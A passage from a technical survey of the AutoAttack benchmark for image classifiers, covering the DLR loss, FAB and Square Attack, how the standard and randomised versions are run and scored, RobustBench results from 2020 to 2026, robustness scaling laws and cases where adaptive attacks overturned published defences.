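The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the numerator, for a correctly classified image, is already the gap between the top two. If the denominator used the second-highest logit instead, it would equal that gap, and the loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image, with no gradient to follow.

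Because the formula includes the third logit, the loss can rise without the top two classes getting any closer to a tie. If the third logit falls from 3 to 2 while the others stay at 10 and 8, the loss rises from −2/7 to −2/8. The attack therefore favours points where one rival class's logit is close to the correct class's and the rest are well below. The formula also fails if the top three logits are equal, since it then divides zero by zero. To prevent this, the adversarial-attacks-pytorch library adds 10⁻¹² to the denominator.

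For a targeted attack on class t, the loss becomes

DLR_t(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎))

With the original denominator, this loss would always be −1 when t was the third-highest class. Averaging the third and fourth logits avoids this but requires a model with at least four classes. For the logits 10, 8, 3 and 1, the denominator is 10 − 2 = 8. The targeted loss is −2/8 for the second class and −7/8 for the third.

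Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD with different losses on four defended networks where cross-entropy worked badly. Replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted DLR loss lowered the measured robust accuracy by 12 to 30 percentage points. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the untargeted losses usually gave results within a few points of each other.

### FAB: DeepFool with a pull towards the original image

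Both versions of Auto-PGD look for a high loss anywhere within the budget. The third attack, from Croce and Hein's *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2020), looks for the smallest perturbation instead. It uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool to find the nearest rival class, but changes the rest of the procedure in four ways.

*A pull towards the original image.* DeepFool takes the shortest path from its current point to the boundary, which may lead away from the original image. FAB computes two moves to the same approximate boundary: δ, the shortest from the current point x, and δ₀, the shortest from the original image x₀. It then combines the two destinations:

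x_new = (1 − α)(x + ηδ) + α(x₀ + ηδ₀)

α = min( ‖δ‖ / (‖δ‖ + ‖δ₀‖), α_max )

If x is very close to the boundary, δ is short and α is small, so the new point stays near x. This makes sense because the linear approximation is made at x and is less reliable further away. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, α_max is 0.1 and η is 1.05. Like DeepFool's factor of 1.02, η pushes the point slightly past the boundary.

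FAB finds the nearest point on the approximate boundary that is also a valid image, rather than clipping an invalid step afterwards. In a two-pixel image with values (0.5, 0.5), suppose the nearest rival class scores 3.3 below the predicted class, and the rival's gradient minus the predicted class's is (3, 4). DeepFool's step is (0.396, 0.528). Clipping the second value at 1 reduces the step to (0.396, 0.5), which closes only 3.19 of the 3.3 gap. FAB also raises the second value by 0.5 but raises the first by 0.433, which closes the whole gap.

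If the gap were 4, no valid image would lie on the approximate boundary, because raising both values to 1 would close only 3.5 of it. FAB would then move to the corner (1, 1), the valid point closest to the boundary. Finding the exact solution mainly requires sorting the pixel values, which takes little time compared with running the network.

DeepFool stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. FAB instead records the adversarial example, moves the point 10% of the way back towards the original image, computes a new approximation of the boundary and continues. This lets it follow the boundary and find successively closer adversarial examples.

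After the last iteration, FAB searches for the decision boundary on the straight line between its best adversarial example and the original image. If the rival class leads by 0.2 at the adversarial example and trails by 3.8 at the original, linear interpolation puts the boundary 5% of the way back to the original. FAB runs the network at that point, replaces one end of the line with that point, and repeats the calculation, for three steps in all.

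The function f(x, y) = 1 − xy illustrates the effect. Starting from (1, 0), DeepFool stopped at a distance of 1, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.82. If we ignore the pixel range, FAB's first step leads to (1, 1.05), and the backward step moves the point to (1, 0.945). The gradient has a different direction there, so the next step leads to about (1.05, 0.95), at a distance of 0.96 from the start. Without the pull towards the starting point, this distance would have been 0.98. After six iterations it is 0.84, and the final search shortens it to 0.83.

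Croce and Hein tested most of these changes separately on an adversarially trained MNIST network with ℓ∞ perturbations. Adding only the pull to DeepFool lowered the measured robust accuracy. Adding the pull also strengthened the attack when it included the backward step and the number of random restarts stayed the same. The full attack with 100 restarts was the strongest version. These results support the design, but they come from only one network, so they don't show how much each change contributes on others.

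A broader comparison covered six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five budgets each. The table gives the average robust accuracy over these 30 cases, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Norm | DeepFool | PGD, 100 restarts | FAB, 10 restarts | FAB, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 58.8% | 46.1% | 46.2% | 45.5% |
| ℓ2 | 56.1% | 44.9% | 36.4% | 35.6% |

In the worst single case, robust accuracy measured with DeepFool was 78 points higher than with the best attack in the ℓ∞ norm and 91 points higher in the ℓ2 norm. But DeepFool was much faster because it runs once and stops at the first adversarial example. PGD's poor ℓ2 average is partly due to a network with masked gradients. On a simplified version of ImageNet, with ten restarts each, PGD was slightly stronger than FAB in both norms.

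Like DeepFool on logits, FAB isn't affected by their scale. Croce and Hein showed why this matters on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget ε of 8/255. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 90.2%. After they divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced it to 12.9% with a step size of ε/10 and to 2.5% with ε/2. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% on the original network without any adjustment.

Like DeepFool, the basic form of FAB computes a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and one chosen rival, so the computation per iteration no longer depends on the number of classes. It still counts any wrong answer as a success.

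### Square Attack: random search without gradients

The other three attacks need useful gradients, whether of a loss or of the logits. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use only the scores that the model returns. Their attack makes a random change to the image and keeps it only if it lowers the margin

L = z_y − max_{k≠y} z_k

The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the two highest logits for a picture of a cat are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the margin is 1. The attack keeps a change that moves them to 1.8 and 1.1, because this reduces the margin to 0.7. If the next change produces 1.9 and 0.9, the margin rises to 1, so the attack discards that change and tries another from the same point. It stops when the margin falls below zero.

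For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it shifts the red, green and blue values by +ε or −ε, choosing the three signs at random. Every later change has these steps:

1. Take the current side length h from a fixed schedule and place an h by h square at a random position.
2. For each colour, choose +2ε or −2ε at random and add it to all the values of that colour in the square.
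3. Clip every value to the budget and the valid pixel range, run the model, and keep the change if the margin is lower.

Adding 2ε is enough to turn a shift of −ε into one of +ε, and the clipping removes any excess, so each value in the square ends up at one edge of its permitted interval. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose these extreme values because successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually have nearly all their entries at +ε or −ε.

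The squares shrink as the search proceeds, much as Auto-PGD's steps do. The schedule starts with a share p of the image's pixels and halves it after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. The side length is the whole number closest to the square root of p times the number of pixels. AutoAttack starts with p = 0.8 and stops after 5,000 queries without compressing the schedule, so the last two halvings never happen. On a 32 by 32 image from CIFAR-10, this gives the following squares:

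| Iterations | Share of pixels | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 80% | 29 pixels |
| 11 to 50 | 40% | 20 |
| 51 to 200 | 20% | 14 |
| 201 to 1,000 | 10% | 10 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 5% | 7 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 2.5% | 5 |
| 4,001 to 5,000 | 1.25% | 4 |

The attack uses squares because the first layer of a convolutional network applies small square filters at every position in the image. A change affects a filter's output most when it covers the whole filter. If 36 pixels are changed, a 3 by 3 filter fits inside a 6 by 6 square in 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle in 14, and a 3 by 12 rectangle in 10. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, a shape as close to a square as possible contains the most positions. Their argument covers only how strongly the first layer can respond, so it does not prove that squares are best for changing the final answer.

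An experiment on an ordinary ResNet-50 network for ImageNet supports the choice. With a budget of 0.05, every version of the attack succeeded on all the images, but the number of queries varied widely.

| Changed region | Signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Square | Independent for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
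| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

In the ℓ2 version, a larger change in one place leaves less of the budget for the rest of the image. The attack therefore picks two square windows, removes the perturbation from one and uses the freed budget to strengthen the perturbation in the other.

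Random search is slower than following a good gradient, but it does not depend on the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST network with an ℓ2 budget of 2, although Mądry and colleagues had trained it against ℓ∞ perturbations. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced the network's accuracy to 59.8%, while a single run of Square Attack reduced it to 16.7%, so PGD had missed many adversarial examples.

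### The standard test and its scoring rule

The standard version of AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms runs the four attacks in a fixed order. The last column of this table gives the approximate number of forward and backward passes each attack uses on an image it fails to break.

| Order | Attack | Settings | Passes per unbroken image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Untargeted, 100 iterations, one run | 200 |
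| 2 | Auto-PGD with the DLR loss | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 1,800 |
| 3 | FAB | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each | 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | Untargeted, 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The target classes are the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. On ImageNet, they leave out 990 wrong classes, but an attack that ends in one of those still counts as successful.

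In August 2020, AutoAttack switched from untargeted to targeted versions of FAB and Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, according to its code repository (Croce and Hein, 2020, *AutoAttack*). The earlier version ran both with five random restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeted Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 cases, and targeted FAB did so in 29 of 32.

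The comparison favoured the targeted attacks somewhat because they got nine runs, one for each target, while the untargeted attacks got five. The untargeted versions still usually did better on MNIST. Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions anyway because Square Attack was stronger than both on that dataset.

AutoAttack is called "parameter-free" because the user has no parameters to set. The attacks still have many parameters, including the momentum of 0.75 and the initial square size of 80%, but Croce and Hein fixed them for all models and datasets. Two laboratories that test the same model with the same version of AutoAttack should therefore get nearly the same result, with small differences due to random starting points and Square Attack's random choices.

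AutoAttack first runs the model on the unaltered images, then runs the four attacks in turn. An image counts as robust only if the model classified the unaltered version correctly and all four attacks failed. The robust accuracy is often lower than the accuracy under any single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

A defence called k-winners-take-all shows how much this matters. It makes the network's output jump as the input changes. One network with this defence had an accuracy of 79.3% without an attack. Auto-PGD reduced that to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with the targeted DLR loss. FAB did not reduce it at all, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. Only 18.5% of the images were still classified correctly under all four attacks.

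Each of the four attacks failed badly on at least one network in testing. For each network, Croce and Hein compared the robust accuracy under each attack with the lowest accuracy under any of the four. The largest difference was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. An evaluator who could run only one of the four would do best with the last, but could still overestimate robustness considerably.

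### What a run costs

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. An image needs at most about 200 passes if the first attack succeeds and about 9,700 if all four fail, so a robust model takes longer to test than a weak one.

In *Less is More* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each stage adds. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 and recorded the success rate, the average number of passes per image and the total running time on one graphics card. The table gives cumulative figures for an adversarially trained network and one with the k-winners-take-all defence.

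| After | Adversarial training: success | Passes | Time | k-winners-take-all: success | Passes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 28.6% | 196 | 73 s | 65.6% | 142 | 21 s |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 32.2% | 1,440 | 556 s | 76.7% | 610 | 197 s |
| FAB | 32.2% | 3,290 | 1,257 s | 76.7% | 1,210 | 362 s |
| Square Attack | 32.2% | 6,683 | 2,452 s | 86.3% | 1,766 | 693 s |

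On the adversarially trained network, FAB and Square Attack took more than three quarters of the running time and broke no further images. The results for two other adversarially trained networks were almost the same. At this speed, the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take nearly seven hours. Random starting points typically changed the success rate on these three networks by 0.1 points or less.

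Melis and colleagues recommend running only the two versions of Auto-PGD on standard robust models and keeping the full test for models that may have masked gradients. This saves a lot of time when testing many versions of a well-understood method. It is riskier for a new defence, because its designers often don't know that it masks gradients. Without Square Attack, the test would have overstated the robust accuracy of the k-winners-take-all network by about ten points, with no sign that anything was wrong.

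FAB runs third, so the table counts only the images it adds after both versions of Auto-PGD have failed. A small count therefore doesn't show that FAB is a weak attack. In Croce and Hein's tests on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, FAB on its own usually came within a point of Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. If FAB ran second, most of the images on which both attacks succeed would count toward its total.

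### The version for randomised defences

The scoring rule assumes that a model always classifies the same image the same way. If its output varies from run to run, an altered image may fool it once and fail the next time. Croce and Hein therefore adapted the attacks for such models. Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at each point, as in expectation over transformation. Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average margin over 20 runs of the model.

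Croce and Hein left out FAB on randomised models because it returns points very close to the decision boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct answer. Cross-entropy has an advantage on these models because maximising it keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class after the answer has changed, which moves the image further past the boundary. In all nine of their tests on six randomised models, three of which were tested at two budgets each, Auto-PGD gave a lower accuracy with cross-entropy than with the untargeted DLR loss.

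Croce and Hein ran each model five times on the same adversarial examples and averaged its accuracy. For the combined figure, they kept one adversarial example per image, the one the model misclassified most often.

The released version for randomised models includes only the two untargeted forms of Auto-PGD. Omitting Square Attack is partly justified by the experiments. In the seven tests that used it, Square Attack left at least 73% accuracy, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left between 7% and 49%. But without it, every attack in this version depends on gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that these attacks can be ineffective when a randomised model also masks its gradients.

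The user also has to select this version. According to the same paper, the standard version prints only an easily missed warning when it detects a randomised model, then continues running.

The standard version's results on such a model are hard to interpret. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), who wrote a modified version of the code called *AutoAttackFix*, point out that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run of the model. Suppose a model misclassifies an altered image one time in ten. If AutoAttack happens to check a run in which the model is wrong, it records a success and stops attacking the image. The model will still classify that altered image correctly nine times in ten, although a longer search might have found a perturbation that fools it nearly every time.

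## What AutoAttack showed about published defences, 2020 to 2026

Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. The designers of these defences had already published robust accuracies, which Croce and Hein could compare with their own results. They used the designers' trained networks where they could and otherwise retrained the models from the released code. Some researchers did not reply or had nothing to share, so the sample favours teams that make their work available.

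### The 2020 evaluation

The sample included 49 deterministic models, 43 trained against ℓ∞ and six against ℓ2 perturbations. For 48 of them, Croce and Hein measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The exception was a CIFAR-10 model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.81% and 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its designers had run PGD for 200 iterations from 180 starting points, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

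The median reduction in robust accuracy was about four percentage points, roughly what a stronger search should achieve on a sound defence. But 13 models lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The worst case was an MNIST model whose robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Some of the original papers had used only part of the test set, which may explain small differences but not losses of this size.

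The following table shows five of the CIFAR-10 models. Mądry and colleagues' network is the standard example of adversarial training. Pang and colleagues replaced the usual training loss, Xiao and colleagues proposed k-winners-take-all, Chan and colleagues regularised the network's input gradients, and Wang and Zhang used a variant of adversarial training. The budget is 0.031 for Xiao and colleagues' model and 8/255 (about 0.0314) for the others.

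| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
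| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |

The three gradient-based attacks give results within half a point of each other on the adversarially trained network, but the choice of attack changes the result by at least 40 points on the other four models.

Pang and colleagues' network appeared almost immune to Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but changing the loss function reduced its accuracy to zero. Random search did best on k-winners-take-all but worst on Chan and colleagues' network, where it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the images while both versions of Auto-PGD succeeded on nearly all of them.

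Even AutoAttack's combined accuracy figure can overestimate a defence's robustness. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts against the k-winners-take-all defence, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%, less than half the accuracy under the standard test.

They also counted how often each attack alone gave a lower figure than the original paper. Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss did so for 45 of the 49 models, FAB for 39, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 21, and Square Attack for 17, including all nine MNIST models. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy improves the step sizes but keeps the customary loss, so better step sizes alone would have corrected fewer than half of the published figures.

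AutoAttack's version for randomised models found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers reported in all nine tests. The reduction exceeded 10 points in seven tests and 25 points in three. Accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3% for a model by Yang and colleagues that reconstructs images from randomly chosen pixels and also uses adversarial training, and from 47.6% to 9.9% for a classifier by Grathwohl and colleagues. For the six tests of Grathwohl and colleagues' models, the exact reductions are uncertain because Croce and Hein had to extrapolate the "reported" figures from published results at other budgets, but most of the reductions are too large for the uncertainty to matter.

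### Adversarial training held up

The most robust models in the evaluation all used adversarial training or a variation of it. Mądry and colleagues' network, published two years earlier, had a robust accuracy only three points below its reported figure. Seven of the other CIFAR-10 models in the main comparison had reported higher robust accuracy than this older network but had lower accuracy under AutoAttack.

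Pang and colleagues' work shows that a defence built on a new idea can owe much of its robustness to adversarial training. They trained one version of their model with a new loss alone and another with the same loss on adversarial examples. The adversarially trained version kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the other kept none. The new loss may have contributed to the 43.48%, but it gave no robustness by itself.

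One MNIST model allows an independent check on AutoAttack. The model's designers trained it so that they could prove its robustness image by image, and they certified 93.32% of the test images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. Under AutoAttack, the model still classified 93.96% correctly. The true robust accuracy must lie between these figures, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 percentage points. Few models allow such a check, because proofs for ordinary networks usually give much lower bounds.

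### RobustBench

The 2020 evaluation grew into a permanent ranking, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which fixed the datasets and budgets so that results from different papers would be comparable. The main tasks are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. A separate ranking covers common corruptions such as fog and noise, and reports average accuracy across them, with no attacker searching for the worst one.

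The maintainers rerun AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves. They also mark the models that used extra training data, since this makes a large difference. They exclude three kinds of model, which often make attacks fail without becoming more robust:

- *Models whose gradients are generally zero*, for example because they round the pixel values. The substitute gradients that would help an attacker have to be designed for each defence.
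- *Models with random behaviour.* Robust accuracy has no single meaning when the answers vary, and random gradients weaken the standard attacks.
- *Models that solve an optimisation problem for every image they classify.* Computing a gradient through this process is very difficult or expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules may bias the ranking, and they promise to relax them if a reliable standard test for the excluded models appears. They considered reliable figures more important than making every defence eligible. A defence's absence from RobustBench is therefore not evidence against it, but its designers have to support their claim with an adaptive attack.

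AutoAttack's result isn't final, even for eligible models. Anyone may submit a stronger evaluation, and AutoAttack gives a warning when its result may be unreliable. A column called "best known robust accuracy" gives the lowest figure from any valid attack, which is the most accurate estimate because every attack gives an upper bound. The RobustBench website describes AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

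The AutoAttack and best known columns usually differ very little. The leading CIFAR-10 model of 2021 had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known figure of 66.56%. In at least one case, though, the difference changed which model ranked first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse, a 2024 model, first with 75.28% robust accuracy, while the tables published with the *RobustBench* software (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) rank it second with 73.10%. The *RobustBench* tables use the best known figures, so another attack had presumably found adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed.

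### How the top CIFAR-10 score rose

The models below led the RobustBench tables in turn, starting with the best model of the 2020 evaluation. Most are WideResNets, a type of convolutional network. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is a multiplier for its width.

| Date of the model | Network | Additional training images | Accuracy without an attack | Robust accuracy |
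|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | Real | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | Generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16, a modified design | Generated | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | Generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2024 model still leads the tables. Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher figure, 74.97%, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), but their model is not in the tables. They report an improvement of 3.9 points, measured against the 71.07% of 2023. The improvement over the 2024 model is 1.3 points.

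Extra data contributed most. When trained without additional images, the same network as the October 2020 model reached only 57.14%, almost nine points lower. Network size mattered less. The smaller WideResNet-28-10 from the same project reached 62.76% with additional images, about three points below the large network. The gap between these two sizes was again about three points in 2023. The modified design of 2023 added only 0.4 points.

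Croce and Hein had observed in 2020 that larger models were not necessarily more robust. The two findings are compatible because the 2020 comparison mixed many training methods, and a poor method on a large network can easily do worse than a good one on a small network. When the training method is the same, the larger network is usually more robust.

From 2021, researchers replaced the additional real images with images from generative models, mostly diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in the training data of a vision transformer and tested the resulting networks with 40 steps of PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. The network trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images classified 56.85% of images correctly under attack. With nine generated images for every original one, that figure rose to 73.77%, and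 accuracy without an attack rose from 77.16% to 94.40%.

They attribute the gain to reduced overfitting, since a transformer can fit the 50,000 original training images too closely. This also helps explain why transformers had previously done worse than WideResNets on CIFAR-10 but led on ImageNet, which has far more images. Longer training brought a further gain, with their larger transformer reaching 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000.

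Progress has been slower on harder datasets. The leading ImageNet model in the RobustBench tables, also a transformer, has a robust accuracy of 59.68% at half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. The leading CIFAR-100 model has 42.66%, and Wu and colleagues reached 44.07%.

Robust models also make more mistakes on unaltered images. Bunzel compared RobustBench models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were less accurate by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 in the ℓ∞ norm, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. For many CIFAR models he had to use a related network for the comparison. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap was 14.0 points, so part of the larger figure comes from imperfect matching. An ordinary WideResNet in the tables classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none after AutoAttack.

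### Scaling laws for robustness

If more data and larger networks keep helping, researchers should be able to predict how far the score will rise. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. The simplest form is

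L(N, D) = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and dataset. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

Image quality affects how best to use additional computation. With a good image generator, one fit puts the best use of ten times the computation at a network about 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. With the worst generator, the network should be 5.4 times as large and the dataset only 1.9 times as large, because additional poor images improve the network less.

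By these formulas, the leading model of early 2023 was too large for the data its designers had used. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, using the same computation but more images. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about one point more than the larger network. This is good evidence that the formulas are useful within or near the range of the experiments. The group's 73.71% record came from a larger network that processed 500 million training images, counting repetitions. Another of the group's networks, trained without any real CIFAR-10 images, reached 71.7%.

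Even with perfect generated images, the formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. The record model used a little over 10²¹. The forecast extends nearly nine orders of magnitude beyond that, so it could be badly wrong, and the formulas describe only WideResNets trained with one method. Wu and colleagues' transformer, a different kind of network, has already done better, though only slightly so far.

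*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 study, also found diminishing returns, using six types of black-box test instead of AutoAttack. On average, a tenfold increase in training data reduced the attacks' success rate by about 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by about 13.4%. The tests include random changes and ordinary image corruptions, so these figures are weak evidence of how models handle the worst perturbation within a budget. Some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets did better than models trained on much larger ones, which fits the finding that data quality matters.

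### How well do people do?

To find out why robustness might level off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified after AutoAttack. Three members of the team tried to classify the altered images and then the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images. Assuming that people would correctly classify all the other altered images, the team estimated average human accuracy on the full test set at 90.46%.

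Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because they no longer clearly depicted the labelled object. For about 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong class as the network. In one example, people no longer saw the labelled horse. A perturbation within the 8/255 budget can therefore change an image's apparent class, at least when an attack targets a robust network and the image has only 32 by 32 pixels. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

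The human figure is not directly comparable to the network's robust accuracy, because AutoAttack searched for images that would fool the network, not the three people. A direct attack on human vision might succeed more often. The study is also very small, and its participants knew the research. The close match between the human estimate and the predicted limit of 90% may therefore be partly a coincidence. The invalid images are stronger evidence, because they show directly that a model can lose accuracy by not predicting a label that no longer fits the picture.

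### AutoAttack in research of 2025 and 2026

Many papers now choose between versions of a model using an attack that takes less computation, then run AutoAttack once on the full test set as the final evaluation. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) does this to test its proposed method for stopping networks trained on one-step adversarial examples from suddenly losing their robustness to stronger attacks. It selects each network with ten-step PGD and reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.20 points over four runs.

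That result is less than half a point above the strongest earlier fast method, and the comparison uses published figures instead of new runs. With differences this small, variation between training runs matters as much as the quality of the attack. FAB and Square Attack broke no images that the two versions of Auto-PGD had missed. Melis and colleagues had found the same on other adversarially trained networks.

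*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which calls AutoAttack the most widely trusted test of robustness, also reports the worst case over four older attacks. For one WideResNet with an earlier defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.73% under those four attacks combined and 48.10% under AutoAttack. On such models, AutoAttack is now only slightly stronger than a careful combination of older attacks, and its main benefit is that everyone runs the same test.

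Randomised defences are still hard to rank against other defences. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built a network from units that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states. It reached 76.63% on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, which is higher than any RobustBench entry. But they used AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which omits FAB and Square Attack, and they warn that its scores are not directly comparable with those from the standard version. They ran Square Attack and transfer attacks separately to check for gradient masking. Given how much accuracy the randomised defences lost in the 2020 tests, the result of an adaptive attack by another team would be more convincing than this score.

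Other researchers use AutoAttack to test theories about why adversarial examples exist. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of one class vary in only about 20. A set with that many dimensions comes close to almost every image, so a small perturbation can reach it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack had sets of lower dimension, as this explanation predicts. The correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

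Hoak, Li and McDaniel ran AutoAttack on 144 models to test whether networks that process images more like people do are more robust. They found a weak relationship when they averaged over many measures of similarity to human vision.

AutoAttack can run directly on only some vision-language models, which process both images and text. The widely used CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a cat". The similarity scores can serve as logits, so AutoAttack can run on CLIP as on any other classifier. A model that answers in free text has no fixed list of class scores, so an evaluator must first decide what counts as a wrong answer and which loss the attack should increase.

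The evidence on these models is mostly indirect. Salvatore and colleagues found that the images CLIP matches strongly with a description fill more than 135,000 of the 150,528 dimensions of its input space, even when the description is gibberish. By their account, CLIP should be about as vulnerable as an ordinary classifier, but the number of dimensions doesn't measure its robust accuracy.

Bartoldson and colleagues also showed GPT-4 the 2,629 altered images that had fooled their WideResNet. It classified 44.12% of them correctly, compared with about 64% for the three people. This was a transfer test, since AutoAttack had optimised the images against the WideResNet. The result does not set an upper bound on GPT-4's accuracy under an attack on all 10,000 test images, because the test included only images that had fooled the WideResNet.

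## Where AutoAttack's verdict can mislead, 2020 to 2026

Croce and Hein fixed AutoAttack's settings in 2020, so designers of later defences have known exactly which four attacks it runs. A defence can score well because it stops those attacks in particular. This is one reason the maintainers of RobustBench accept outside evaluations with adaptive attacks.

It is easy to deliberately build a defence that AutoAttack wrongly rates as robust. A designer can start with a vulnerable network on which FAB and Square Attack happen to do badly, then add a step that rounds numbers very finely. The rounding hardly changes the network's outputs, but it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so both versions of Auto-PGD fail too. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing gradients and break the network as easily as before.

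### Thirteen defences that adaptive attacks had already tested

Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested whether this had made newer defences robust by attacking thirteen from three leading machine-learning conferences. They reduced the robustness of every one substantially below its published level, using the threat models that the designers had stated. All but one of the design teams replied, and those that did accepted that the attacks worked.

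The researchers picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences. The table below shows four of the thirteen.

| Defence | Designers' figure | After the adaptive attack | What the original tests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% accuracy | Gradients were valid only in a tiny neighbourhood |
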